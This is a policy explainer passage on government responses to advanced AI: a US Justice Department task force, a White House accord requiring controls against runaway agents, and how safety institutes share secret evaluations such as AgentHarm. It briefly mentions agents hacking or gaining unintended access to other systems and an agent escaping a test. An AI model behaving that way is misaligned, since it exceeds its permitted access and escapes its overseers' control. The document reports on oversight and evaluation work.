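The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, to coordinate its cases and work with Clayton's group. The task force's founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors need a person or company to charge, and the main American computer crime law generally requires an intentional break-in, so a developer that accidentally lost control of an agent may not have violated it. Kupor has suggested relying on product liability law, which can make a company pay for damage it did not intend.

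The voluntary White House accord of September deals more directly with runaway agents. Its six signatories agreed to controls that would stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, Crowell & Moring reported. On 3 December, officials met the companies and set deadlines. The companies are to announce by 31 December how they will introduce these controls and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The companies will write the standards themselves, so the deadlines alone give little indication of how strict the controls will be.

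### What countries can still share

Secret tests are hard to share with other countries. Suppose the NSA tells Singapore's AI institute that a model scored above the threshold on a classified test. Without the questions or the threshold, the institute can't check the judgement or compare it with its own results. It would have to build another test and persuade the developer to give it access to the model.

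Kyle promised in 2025 that AISI would share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In practice, AISI shares more with some allies than with others. In its research agenda, it describes the British and American governments and national security partners as the main audience for its findings, and says it engages "broadly" with other institutes. It also acknowledges that it cannot publish all its methods.

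Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have mostly shared testing methods. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, for example, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, partly to learn how language and test design affect the results.

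AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which lets other institutes run their own secret questions in the same way. It also published AgentHarm, a set of tasks that measures whether agents refuse harmful requests, but kept some of the tasks private. Other institutes can therefore study the method, while developers can't train a model on the whole test. Governments with close intelligence ties can go further and publish results together, as Britain and the United States did with their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

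Research on unintended harm is often easier to share. A description of how an agent escaped a test may need some details removed, but it doesn't reveal what an intelligence agency knows about a foreign state. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI, building secure places to test it and responding to incidents. Sharing embarrassing incident reports is much harder than agreeing on priorities, and governments have yet to show that they will do it routinely.
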